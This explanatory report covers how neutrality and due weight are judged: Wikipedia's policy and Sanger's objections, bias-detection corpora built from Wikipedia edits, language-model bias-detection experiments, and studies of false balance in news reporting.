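The policy illustrates the last rule with a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving disputes this. The sentence names one person on each side, so its stance balance is a perfect zero, but it gives a view that almost everyone accepts the same standing as one held by a tiny minority.

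Wikipedia judges a view's prominence by its standing in reliable sources, not by its popularity with the public or Wikipedia's own editors. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a practical test in 2003. An editor should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works and name prominent adherents of a significant minority view. A view with hardly any adherents doesn't belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own.

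The article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, while the article on the flat Earth can discuss the idea at length if readers can tell what the mainstream view is. Wikipedia's *Neutrality does not mean relativism* quotes a further condition, that a fringe theory can appear in a mainstream article only if reliable sources seriously connect the two. When reputable sources disagree and are about equally prominent, editors describe both positions.

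Editors can also give a view too much weight through where they place it on the page or which pictures and statements they put next to it. An early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy recommended putting objections in their own section, because refuting them one by one makes them look worse. The current policy discourages such sections because readers may take the main text as true and the separate section as doubtful.

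### Checking one article

Suppose an editor wants to check the 800 words on the public debate in the article about the congestion charge.

1. **List the reliable sources.** The editor finds 30, including transport studies, national newspapers and a traders' magazine.
2. **Estimate each view's prominence.** The editor counts the sources that discuss each view seriously. Some discuss more than one, so the counts add up to 40.
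3. **Compare these shares with the article's.**

| View | Sources | Share of the 40 | Words in the article | Share of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge cuts traffic and pollution | 20 | 50% | 400 | 50% |
| It falls hardest on low-paid workers | 12 | 30% | 40 | 5% |
| It harms small shops | 8 | 20% | 200 | 25% |
| It is a secret plan to track drivers | 0 | 0% | 160 | 20% |

The editor should expand the passage on low-paid workers and cut the one on the secret plan. The difference of five percentage points on shops is too small to matter.

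The policy has no formula like this, and the percentages look more exact than they are. Under this formula, a study with a chapter on low-paid workers counts the same as a newspaper report with two paragraphs on them. *Notability vs. prominence*, another Wikipedia essay, treats a view's prominence as an editorial judgment about how reliable, verifiable and widely accepted it is.

### Which sources count

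The choice of sources can change the result more than any of the counting. Suppose six of the eight sources on shops are traders' magazine articles that discuss only shops. If the editor judges the magazine unreliable, the total falls from 40 to 34 and the shops' share from 20% to 6%. The same 200 words on shops now look like about four times too many.

The magazine's support for shopkeepers isn't enough to exclude it as a source. Johnson and colleagues explain that Wikipedia's editors distinguish a biased source, which represents one viewpoint, from an unreliable one, which gets facts wrong. A government website may present only the official position and still be the best source for it.

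A source's reliability also depends on how it is used. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, English Wikipedia's editors generally trusted the technology site CNET only for articles from before October 2020, *Forbes* only for articles by staff, and *HuffPost* only on subjects other than politics. They generally rejected posts on X, except as sources for what people said about themselves. Editors keep a list of such judgements on sources that come up often, but can decide differently in a particular case.

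Wikipedia editors disagree about whether reliability should come first. The talk page archive *Neutral point of view/Archive 61* records a dispute from September 2022. One editor added the words "in reliable sources" to a sentence about weighing contrasting views, on the grounds that unreliable sources have zero weight. Another removed them, arguing that a view's prominence doesn't depend on whether some editors call a source reliable.

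In November 2025, Wales objected that the opening sentence of the English article "Gaza genocide" presented a disputed allegation as fact, according to Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias*. He suggested opening with a statement that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had described or rejected the characterisation. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* calls the article "deeply-sourced". Both sides can appeal to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which forbids stating seriously contested claims as facts or facts as opinions. Whether the claim is seriously contested depends partly on how much a government's denial should count compared with the findings of scholars and legal bodies.

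### Larry Sanger's objection

Larry Sanger, the philosopher who founded Wikipedia with Wales, drafted early versions of the policy. He left the project in 2002 and thinks his successors have reversed the policy. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that when an article covers a controversy, readers should be unable to tell which side its authors are on.

Sanger's best argument concerns the first step of the check above, deciding which sources are reliable. People with different worldviews disagree about this, so the editors' decision influences which views will then look significant. He thinks that Wikipedia's choices favour Western, academic, secular and progressive institutions.

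One of his examples is the theory that the virus behind Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. He writes that in the first years of the pandemic, Wikipedia's editors either kept the theory out of articles or labelled it a conspiracy theory, although mainstream scientists were discussing it seriously by 2021. The example shows a weakness in due weight, because an editor who follows the rule correctly will dismiss a view too early if the accepted sources do.

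Sanger would have editors attribute disputed claims to the people who make them. Editors could write that astronomers regard the flat Earth theory as pseudoscience, but they couldn't state as fact that it is. He would also delete the policy's warning against "false balance", because calling a balance false means deciding who is right. His general rule is to give competing views about equal space.

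The early policy only partly supports Sanger. It contains, almost word for word, a sentence he quotes from his January 2002 draft, which forbids articles to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". But proportional treatment was also part of the policy from early on. Editors were to give each view space according to how widely experts, or the parties concerned in the dispute, held it. Under the policy, neutrality did not mean giving "equal validity" to repugnant views or treating pseudoscience as the equal of science. The bigger change is in whose views determine the proportions. Shopkeepers and hospital cleaners are concerned parties in a dispute over a congestion charge, but under the present policy their opinions carry weight only to the extent that reliable sources report them.

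The early version also allowed editors to state facts outright and defined a fact as something about which there is "no serious dispute". Sanger now wants universal agreement before an article calls a claim false, which is a stricter test.

The main argument for due weight is that equal space can mislead readers about the state of a debate. With equal space, the theory about tracking drivers would get 200 of the article's 800 words, though no reliable source supports it. An editor could also double a view's space by splitting it into two. Sanger accepts that no encyclopedia can include every view, since "there are many cranks in the world". He also allows that, when many opinions compete, it can make sense to divide the space by how many of the affected people, or of the academics in the field, hold each one. But somebody still has to decide which views to include and whose support to count,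 so applying his rule takes the same kind of judgement he objects to in the present one.

His attribution rule is more useful for scoring texts because raters can often apply it without outside sources. It also catches different faults. An article could match the sources' proportions exactly and still say in its own voice that the charge is a good idea, or it could describe the tracking theory in an even tone but give it far too much space. Raters should record these two faults separately.

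Under the heading "writing for the enemy", the early policy also told editors to add the best published arguments of the other side, preferably citing a prominent person who had made them. Raters could use this idea. It is close to a 4 on the faithfulness scale, and it guards against iron men because the editor must find someone who has made the argument.

English Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger on 22 June 2026. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports that they agreed he had canvassed outside the site by asking his 90,000 followers on X to support his plan for a group on "intellectual diversity". They also concluded that he was not there to help build the encyclopedia. The stated reasons were about his conduct, so the ban didn't settle whether he was right about neutrality.

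### Differences between language editions

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, each with its own editors and rules. Johnson and colleagues found a neutrality policy in 126 of them by checking for a page with a title comparable to the English one. The editions differ in how they interpret and enforce the rule, and some have far fewer news and scientific sources in their own language. A view that is prominent in the sources available to one edition's editors can therefore be almost absent from another's.

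In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, announced a working group on common standards (The Signpost, 2025). *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presents the group's proposed text, which is short and easy to translate because editors of small editions had told the group that they lacked the time and experience to write core policies. Under the proposal, articles must be impartial and reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. The text doesn't mention proportion, so an edition that relied on it alone would have no explicit rule about weight. Discussion of the proposal was due to close on 15 July 2026.

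### Why one political score is not enough

Researchers often reduce neutrality to a single number for how far Wikipedia leans left or right. Johnson and colleagues advise against relying on any one measure and describe what the common ones miss.

- **Sentiment analysis** measures how positive or negative the words are. It can't usually distinguish a neutral sentence about somebody's death from a hostile sentence about a neutral subject.
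- **Slant indexes** count phrases typical of one political side. When Greenstein and Zhu applied one to English Wikipedia's articles on US politics, 60% of the articles contained none of the phrases.
- **Ratings of news outlets** cover few of the sources that editors use. Yang and Colavizza could match only 16.6% of 29 million citations to a political rating. Bias also varies from story to story within an outlet.

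Most quantitative studies measure only tone, because a program can assess it from the article alone. To measure due weight, researchers must choose a set of outside sources, extract each claim, and compare its prominence in the article with its prominence in those sources. If they use only the sources the article cites, they can't detect bias in how editors selected them. With a wider set, they need to separate the editors' choices from those of the press, since editors can't cite a story that no reliable outlet has covered.

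There is also no neutral body of text to compare Wikipedia with. Researchers have often used *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, but some differences in how the two cover US politics arise because Wikipedia's articles are longer and cover more topics.

Four of the five people who wrote these recommendations work for the Wikimedia Foundation. The Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025) criticised an earlier draft for letting a platform tell researchers how to evaluate its own neutrality, and argued that people would be shocked if Google or Facebook did the same. The final version still advises researchers to ask whether their communication will make Wikipedia "weaker or stronger", which could discourage someone with an unwelcome finding. Other researchers can test the technical warnings for themselves by checking how many articles or citations a measure covers.

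Johnson and colleagues also recommend checking due weight across whole topics. A collection of articles on a conflict can be one-sided even if each article is balanced, for example if editors have written articles about one side's atrocities and none about the other's. Studies of US politics on English Wikipedia have found that bias across a topic comes largely from missing content rather than from the content of existing articles.

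## Bias datasets built from Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia's editors often explain a correction in a short comment, and the site keeps the text from before and after each edit. Researchers have used these records to collect hundreds of thousands of examples of biased and neutral writing without paying anyone to label them. Most of the examples are wording changes, so a detector trained on them learns much more about tone than about whether an article covers every side.

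### How a correction becomes training data

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, built the Wiki Neutrality Corpus in four steps:

1. **Find corrections.** They searched revisions from 2004 to 2019 for comments that gave neutrality as the reason, and found 423,823.
2. **Keep small changes.** They dropped revisions that changed more than one sentence, changed more than half the words or altered fewer than four characters. They also dropped those that fixed spelling or grammar, or added references or links.
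3. **Align the text.** A program matched each sentence in the old version with the nearby sentence in the new version that shared the most word sequences with it.
4. **Label the pair.** The earlier sentence counts as biased and the later one as neutral.

This produced 181,496 pairs, including this one:

- **Before:** "He started writing books revealing a vast world conspiracy."
- **After:** "He started writing books alleging a vast world conspiracy."

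"Revealing" a conspiracy implies that it exists, while "alleging" one leaves the question open. The corpus also contains 385,639 sentences that the editor left unchanged next to a corrected sentence, and these count as neutral too.

### Framing bias and epistemological bias

The method goes back to a 2013 paper by Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*. They collected 7,464 articles whose neutrality editors had disputed, and extracted from them 16,819 short edits with comments that mentioned "POV" or "NPOV". They sorted a sample of 100 edits into two types.

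**Framing bias** (57 edits) comes from subjective or one-sided words. One editor replaced "McMansions", a derogatory name for large new houses, with "homes". Another changed "liberated" to "captured" in a sentence about Israeli forces in Jerusalem.

**Epistemological bias** (43 edits) comes from wording that makes a statement seem more or less believable than it should. An editor changed "Kuypers claimed" to "Kuypers stated" because "claimed" casts doubt on what Kuypers said.

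A list of forbidden words can't catch all epistemological bias, because the right verb depends on the facts. In one article, an editor changed "pointed out" to "said". In another, an editor replaced "clearly states" with "points out" in a sentence describing slavery as a cruel practice. "Points out" implies that the statement is true, which is fair only if reliable sources agree that it is.

Recasens and colleagues then tested whether a program could find the biased word in 230 sentences where an editor had changed only that word. The program chose the editor's word 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a method that relied on Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid. The most popular answer among ten crowdworkers per sentence was right 37% of the time. The test is strict because it counts only the editor's choice as correct. In a sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", the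 editor had changed "orthodox", but the program and the crowdworkers both picked "eschew".

### Results on the Wiki Neutrality Corpus

Pryzant and colleagues repeated this test with a detector based on the language model BERT. It found the word the editor had changed 76% of the time, compared with 54% for crowdworkers. The detector had an advantage because it had learned editors' habits from about 50,000 corrections.

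They also trained two programs to rewrite biased sentences. The more accurate one reproduced the editor's exact correction in 46% of test sentences. This figure understates how well the programs did. In a sample of 50 errors, 42% were changes that differed from the editor's, and four fifths of those still made the sentence neutral.

Both tests start with a sentence that an editor has already corrected. A detector for web pages or newspaper columns would first have to decide whether a sentence needs correcting, which is a different task.

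### Later corpora

Fewer than a third of the corpus's pairs involve a single changed word, so later researchers studied longer edits. *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Dadu, 2020) included sentences in which editors had changed several words. WIKIBIAS, a 2021 corpus, contains more than 4,000 hand-labelled sentence pairs and allows for several biased passages in one sentence.

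Li and Zhu (2026), in *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models*, trained three classifiers on WIKIBIAS, one for each type of bias. The third type, demographic bias, covers assumptions about groups such as women or a religion. Their average F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.33 for a single BERT classifier. Framing bias was the easiest to detect, at 0.75, and the other two types scored about 0.5. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. For example, one sentence says that parents founded a school to provide "a rigorous education". The annotators labelled this as framing bias but the classifier did not, and many readers would also see no framing bias in it.

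Researchers have also built bias datasets from Wikipedia edits in other languages. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2019 corpus in Bulgarian, French and English. Smaller Wikipedia editions have fewer corrections to collect.

### Scoring whole documents by comparing revisions

In *It's All Relative*, Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) collected 895,957 pairs of whole-article revisions from before and after a neutrality edit, and trained a program to tell which version was more biased. Like Palomino and colleagues, they chose to compare texts because people disagree about where bias begins.

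The program gives each document a score, *s*, and turns two scores into a probability:

P(A is more biased than B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.73 if A scores one point higher. The score combines contributions from all the words in the document, adjusted for its topic and length. For example, "poorly" adds a lot to the score of a baseball player's biography but little to that of an article on hydrogen storage, where it describes how something burns.

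| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Count words on Wikipedia's "words to watch" list | 63.4% |
| Human (one of the researchers, on 100 pairs) | 74.0% |
| Average the bias predicted for each sentence | 76.0% |
| Suresh and colleagues' faster model | 76.8% |
| Suresh and colleagues' slower model, which reads words in context | 77.6% |

With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by almost nine percentage points, so it doesn't show that the programs beat people.

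Scores are hard to compare between articles on different topics. Among Wikipedia's controversial articles on politics and economics, the highest-scoring included "Anti-Italianism", "Patriotism" and "Genocide denial", and the lowest-scoring included "Macedonia" and "CBC News". Suresh and colleagues attribute these differences to how subjective and controversial the topics are. But an article about hatred has to describe hatred, however fair its author is. The score is therefore safer for comparing texts that share a topic, such as two drafts of an article or several reports of one event, than for ranking articles on different topics.

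### What happens after editors object

Editors can also mark a whole article as disputed by putting a neutrality tag at the top. Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018), in *Mind Your POV*, tested whether this changes how people write. They used ten lists of words associated with bias, such as hedges, positive words and Wikipedia's words to watch, and counted how often each appeared in about 1,700 articles over the 40 revisions before and after a tag.

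After tagging, the trend turned downwards for nine of the ten word lists. The exception was a list of words such as "regret", which presuppose that something is true. By the fortieth revision, strongly subjective words had fallen by 8.7% and words to watch by 5.4%.

The editors whose writing had been corrected changed much less. Across 4,378 of them, use of words from four of the ten lists fell slightly after their first correction, but use of words to watch did not change significantly. Discussing the correction on a talk page made little difference. One likely reason for the smaller change is that a tag stays on the article where every later editor can see it, while a correction usually happens once.

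Pavalanathan and colleagues did not compare the tagged articles with similar untagged ones, which weakens the evidence that tags work. If editors add tags when an article is at its worst, the article would probably have improved somewhat without them. A fall in loaded words also doesn't show that anybody added a missing view.

### How language models judge the same edits

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could apply the neutrality rule without special training. They took 300 texts from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, half from before a correction and half from after, and asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium to label each as biased or neutral. The prompts gave a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's guidelines, or the guidelines with extra detail on biased language. They tested each prompt with and without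 ten labelled examples.

The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination was GPT-4 with Wikipedia's guidelines and no examples. Its accuracy is 64% in the paper's abstract and 63% in the results table. Neither the choice of definition nor step-by-step reasoning made a significant difference.

ChatGPT 3.5 tended to call neutral text biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to miss bias. With the minimal prompt and no examples, both were right 57% of the time, but they would give very different estimates of how much of a corpus is biased. Adding examples reduced the share of texts that ChatGPT 3.5 labelled as biased from 83% to 59%.

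GPT-4 got many of its correct answers by relying on an obviously subjective word, such as "brilliant", but this also led to false alarms. One text reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as fact, although the text attributed the opinion to the advertisement. A detector that relies on such words would also flag "The drivers' group calls the charge unfair", even though Wikipedia tells editors to attribute opinions in this way.

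### Rewrites that change too much

Ashkinaze and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased texts under four sets of instructions. They treated the editors' deletions as correct, so recall is the share of the editor's deleted words that GPT-4 also deleted, and precision is the share of GPT-4's deletions that the editor also made.

| Instructions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text | 0.37 | 0.77 |
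| Rewrite it, changing only what is necessary | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Criticise the text, then rewrite it | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Criticise it, then rewrite it, changing only what is necessary | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 added or removed about 14 words per text, while the editors added or removed about four. The editors mostly deleted words, but GPT-4 added more than it removed. Some of GPT-4's changes did not improve the text. For example, in a caption that mentioned "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", it replaced "noted" with a longer phrase about how widely recognised Brady was.

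Other changes by GPT-4 were arguably better than the editor's. A page on a herbal medicine clinic said it "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds more certain, and one of GPT-4's versions said "claims to treat". Such a change lowers the model's precision figure.

The researchers then showed 147 US crowdworkers pairs of rewrites without saying who had written them. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time. GPT-4 had also tidied the grammar and style, so the crowdworkers may have mistaken better writing for neutrality, which is a risk whenever lay readers rate neutrality.

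Wikipedia editors who participated in *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that text from language models often breaks the neutrality rule by being too positive or promotional. Their complaints are about the models' writing in general, so they don't contradict the crowdworkers' more favorable verdict on single corrections.

### What newer models might achieve

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score of 64% is weak evidence of what current models can do. Two 2026 papers that use corpora of this kind don't provide much better evidence. Li and Zhu did their work in 2023 with Llama 2. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a news-writing system that uses two older models, BART and T5, trained to rewrite biased sentences. It reports "bias reduction" of 82% to 85%, or 92% with help from a large language model, on a test set that combines the Wiki Neutrality Corpus with the developers' own examples.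 These figures measure rewriting rather than detection. The rewrites' similarity to the reference answers was about 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.91 that Pryzant and colleagues got in their own test by copying the biased sentence unchanged.

Training on editors' decisions may matter as much as using a newer model. Suresh and colleagues report that the best sentence classifier in the original WIKIBIAS study, which was trained this way, reached 73% accuracy, although it and GPT-4 were tested on different sentences.

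As Johnson and colleagues point out, most commercial language models were trained on Wikipedia, so a new model might score highly because its training data included the corrected sentences rather than because it can detect bias. Researchers could reduce this risk by testing each model on corrections made after its training data ends.

### How a one-sided article can pass

The filters that reduce noise in the Wiki Neutrality Corpus also remove most edits that add missing views. Suppose the article on the congestion charge ignores low-paid workers, and an editor adds two sentences about them with a reference and labels the edit "NPOV". The filters discard this revision because it changes more than one sentence and adds a reference. They keep an edit that changes "the greedy council" to "the council". A detector trained on the corpus therefore gets many examples of biased wording and almost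 none of missing views.

Suppose the congestion-charge columnist deletes both objections, leaving six calmly worded arguments for the charge. A detector of loaded words would probably rate the new version as less biased, because the word "poison" is gone. But the stance balance would rise from 4 to 6, and readers would no longer learn that anyone objects.

Comparing whole revisions only partly solves this. Suresh and colleagues' pairs can include edits that add a missing view, but their program scores the words without identifying which side each argument supports. In the Wikipedia article on the heritability of IQ, the bias score fell as editors added competing views, but they were also improving the wording. When the researchers applied the program to news, the right-leaning *Washington Examiner* scored low for bias. They read its articles and found that its bias came from giving certain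 views more coverage, which the program was not built to detect.

### Noisy comments, disputed edits and unflagged bias

The corrections contain errors even as labels for wording. Some editors cite neutrality in their comment on a change that has nothing to do with it, such as correcting the name of a battle. Pryzant and colleagues checked 500 pairs and found that 5.6% were noise of this kind. Suresh and colleagues read 100 neutrality edits to whole articles and agreed that 82 reduced bias. They weren't sure about the other 18 but didn't think any made the article more biased.

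Label noise at the lower rate of 5.6% doesn't explain why the language models did badly. When Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly switched that share of the "biased" labels to "neutral" and recalculated the results, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Disputed edits are harder to deal with because each label records one editor's opinion at one moment. Suppose an editor who dislikes the congestion charge changes "charge" to "tax" and cites neutrality, and a supporter then changes it back, also citing neutrality. Both edits could pass the filters, and the corpus would label each word as biased in one pair and neutral in the other. Pavalanathan and colleagues removed reversed edits from their data, but Pryzant and colleagues don't list a filter for them. Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to check an edit's history and the surrounding discussion before judging it,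 which isn't practical for 181,496 pairs. One feasible improvement would be to keep only corrections that survived for several months.

The "neutral" labels may be the least reliable, because an editor who fixes one word hasn't necessarily approved the rest. In one passage about a wrestler's "gimmick" and his "awesome" raps, the editor deleted "awesome" and left "gimmick". The corrected version counts as neutral, so a model that flags "gimmick" as biased is marked wrong. The sentences next to a correction have the same weakness, since the editor may not have read them closely.

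Bias that editors missed can make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose a test has 100 sentences labelled biased and 100 labelled neutral, but ten of the neutral ones are actually biased. A perfect detector would flag 110 sentences, and its measured precision would be 0.91. A detector that had learned to miss the same bias as the editors would score higher.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a panel of Wikipedia editors would be the ideal standard, although it would be hard to recruit. The panel could relabel a few hundred sentences with access to the full article, and mark any bias the original editor missed. Researchers could then measure how often the original labels are wrong in each class before relying on a detector's score.

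## Scoring documents on questions where experts agree

Suppose a web page asks whether the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) causes autism, and gives five arguments that it does and five that it doesn't. The page has a perfect stance balance of zero, but it would mislead readers about the evidence, because large studies have repeatedly found no link. This is false balance, which is presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one.

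Terzian (2025) argues in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* that readers can be misled in this way while reasoning sensibly. Most can't check the evidence themselves, so they use reports of a dispute to judge how settled the question is. They also assume that a news outlet had a reason for quoting both sides. One reader may conclude that both sides have something worthwhile to say, and another that experts are divided. The outlet may have quoted both only to show that one speaker was ignorant, but readers can't tell that from "A says yes, B says no."

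Lobbyists have exploited journalists' habit of giving opposing views equal weight. Schipani, in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, describes how tobacco executives relied largely on this habit to keep a controversy about smoking alive. One executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

### Newspapers and climate change

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) is the best-known measurement of false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories about global warming they found in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Their benchmark came mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-sponsored body that assesses climate research, which had concluded that human activity was contributing to the warming. In the sample, 340 stories dealt with the human contribution.

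| How the article treated human causes of warming | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Presented only the view that humans contribute | 6% |
| Presented both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both views roughly equal attention | 53% |
| Presented both views but emphasised the doubts | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the second group matched the science most closely, so they weren't asking reporters to leave sceptics out. In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasised the human contribution. Evenly split articles became common in 1990, when the issue was becoming more political and a small group of sceptics was beginning to attract attention.

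The evidence on whether such coverage persists is mixed. Boykoff (2007) extended the analysis to television and to 2004, and still found that the norm of balance contributed to poor coverage. But according to Gerken's *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2019), another 2007 study by Boykoff found that balance was declining in climate reporting.

Terzian gives more recent examples. In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited a Green Party campaigner to debate a climate change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" He refused, and the station held the debate with a replacement. In 2022, the BBC's director of editorial policy said that everyone should expect the broadcaster to represent their views appropriately, even if they believe the Earth is flat. These cases show that false balance still occurs, but they don't show how common it is.

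Counting articles also doesn't measure their effect on readers, which requires an experiment. The Inkstain blog post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) objected that surveys had repeatedly found the US public accepting the scientific consensus on warming.

### What readers conclude from paired experts

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether quoting one expert from each side misleads people who already know exactly how many experts take each side. In one experiment, 393 US participants each read a statement about economics and saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. Some also read a short comment from an economist who agreed with the statement and another from one who disagreed.

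| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Technology is a central reason why US median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

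The paired comments made participants see much less agreement among economists on the first two statements, but made little difference on the others. Participants who read the comments were also less inclined to think that economists agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy. The percentages were on the same screen as the comments, and the order in which they appeared didn't affect the results.

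Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments on film reviews. Participants estimated each film's overall score after seeing how many critics had liked or disliked it. Those who also read an extract from the most positive and the most negative review distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effects were small to moderate. In the third experiment, the average estimate for the good films was 84 out of 100 with the paired extracts and 89 without them.

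Some of this effect may come from reading any comments at all. In two of the film experiments, another group read two typical reviews instead of the extremes, and their results fell between those of the other two groups without differing significantly from either. The economics experiment had no such group. Koehler proposes a future test in which people see comments in proportion to expert opinion.

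### Whether a statement about the evidence repairs the damage

A weight-of-evidence statement tells readers which view most of the evidence or most experts support. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested such statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, a statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight participants gave to the contrarians.

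These statements help, but readers may still be misled, since the paired comments misled Koehler's participants even though they had exact figures. The format may matter, as Koehler cites a 2015 study in which figures on the scientific consensus about vaccines and autism worked better with a photograph of scientists who represented the majority.

Another possible remedy is to give the consensus view more speakers. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 887 participants, nearly all students. They watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. The panel had either three people on each side or five supporters of vaccination and one opponent.

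The opponents' arguments made participants less willing to get vaccinated, and outnumbering the opponents five to one didn't reliably reduce this effect. A rebuttal from the pro-vaccination side helped, as did a warning about false balance before the discussion. In both experiments that included the warning, it protected participants' intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude in only one.

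This tested the number of speakers, not the space each side got. In the first two experiments, only one person on each side could speak. In the third, everyone could speak, but the researchers divided the same arguments among them. The result is therefore a reason not to substitute the number of people quoted for the number of arguments. It also suggests that raters should record whether a document includes a response to a discredited claim and a statement of which side the evidence supports.

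### Gerken's case for a different kind of balance

Gerken, a philosopher, tries to reconcile two rules of journalism. One is to report opposing claims without favouring any of them, and the other is to report only claims with a reliable basis. The argument has six steps:

1. Reporting claims evenly misleads readers when the evidence for them is unequal, because most readers lack the expertise to correct for the difference.
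2. Leaving out every poorly supported claim goes too far. New hypotheses start out untested, and scientists often investigate unlikely explanations in order to rule them out. Minority groups may also raise important questions without having the resources to study them.
3. On most questions that scientists investigate, scientific evidence is more reliable than the alternatives.
4. Scientific evidence can be stronger or weaker.
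5. Scientists can usually explain their evidence, and reporters can often pass on a simplified version.
6. Reporters should therefore, whenever feasible, present opposing claims in a way that reflects the nature and strength of the evidence for each.

Gerken calls the conclusion "Epistemically Balanced Reporting". It doesn't require reporters to include every claim, but if they mention a baseless one, they should make clear that there is no good evidence for it.

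Gerken would rather have reporters explain the evidence than just say that experts agree, in part because some readers may take a statement about consensus as a sign of partisan values. For example, reporters could say that a randomised trial supports a claim and explain why such trials are fairly strong evidence. Nobody had tested this principle itself when Gerken wrote, so the support for it is indirect.

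One objection is that somebody has to decide what the evidence shows. Gerken accepts that reporters often lack the expertise, and allows exceptions when they can't explain the evidence accurately. *Should Science Journalists Know Science?* recounts that many people blamed journalists for the scare over MMR and autism. Raters often lack the expertise too, and they can't rely on credentials. *Here's Your Evidence* (2024), a study of Twitter discussions about Covid-19, points out that people the public sees as experts sometimes cite academic articles to support views that most scientists reject.

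A body that publishes its conclusions, such as the IPCC or the panel of economists, is a safer benchmark, although raters still have to choose the body. News coverage is a poor substitute because campaigners can influence it. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a leaked 1998 proposal by industry opponents of action on climate change, who planned to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If raters had used news coverage as their benchmark, a successful campaign would have led them to judge that its views deserved more space.

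The consensus can also be wrong. Gerken acknowledges that scientific evidence is fallible, but explaining the evidence at least shows readers how firm a conclusion is. "Two small studies point this way" is easier to revise than "scientists agree". Raters should use the consensus at the time of publication. The IPCC became more confident over the 1990s, so it would be unfair to judge an article from 1990 by what scientists knew in 2002. But this doesn't help an author who gave extra space to a minority view that later proved right.

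The third objection is that agreement on facts may leave a policy question open. Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles on how to respond to warming, and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent action, and to voluntary and mandatory action. They counted this as bias too, because in their view scientists agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that they found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objects that they confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done.

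This objection is strong. Climate scientists can estimate how much the planet will warm, but whether governments should force companies to cut emissions also depends on the cost and who should pay it. The two questions are easy to mix up. One economist who voted against the statement on taxi prices commented that raising them was "probably a good policy, but some people will lose". The panel counted this as disagreement, although the economist leaned towards the policy.

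### Deviation from due shares

Gerken doesn't say how much space each claim should get, but raters can score a document by comparing the share of space it gives each claim with the share that reliable sources would justify.

1. **Separate the questions.** List the factual questions that the document addresses, and set aside questions of policy or values.
2. **Choose the benchmark.** For each factual question, name the source of the due shares and its date before scoring any documents.
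3. **Count the arguments for each position.** Leave out any claim that the author states only in order to correct it, provided that the benchmark sources support the correction.
4. **Calculate the deviation.**

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ − dᵢ|

Here sᵢ is position i's share of the arguments in the document and dᵢ is its due share, both in percent. The sum is halved because every point one position gains is a point another loses. If 75% of a text's arguments are on one side, it deviates from an even split by ½ × (25 + 25) = 25 points. If reliable sources also divide 75 to 25, the deviation is zero. The formula works for more than two positions, but raters should also record which position got too much space.

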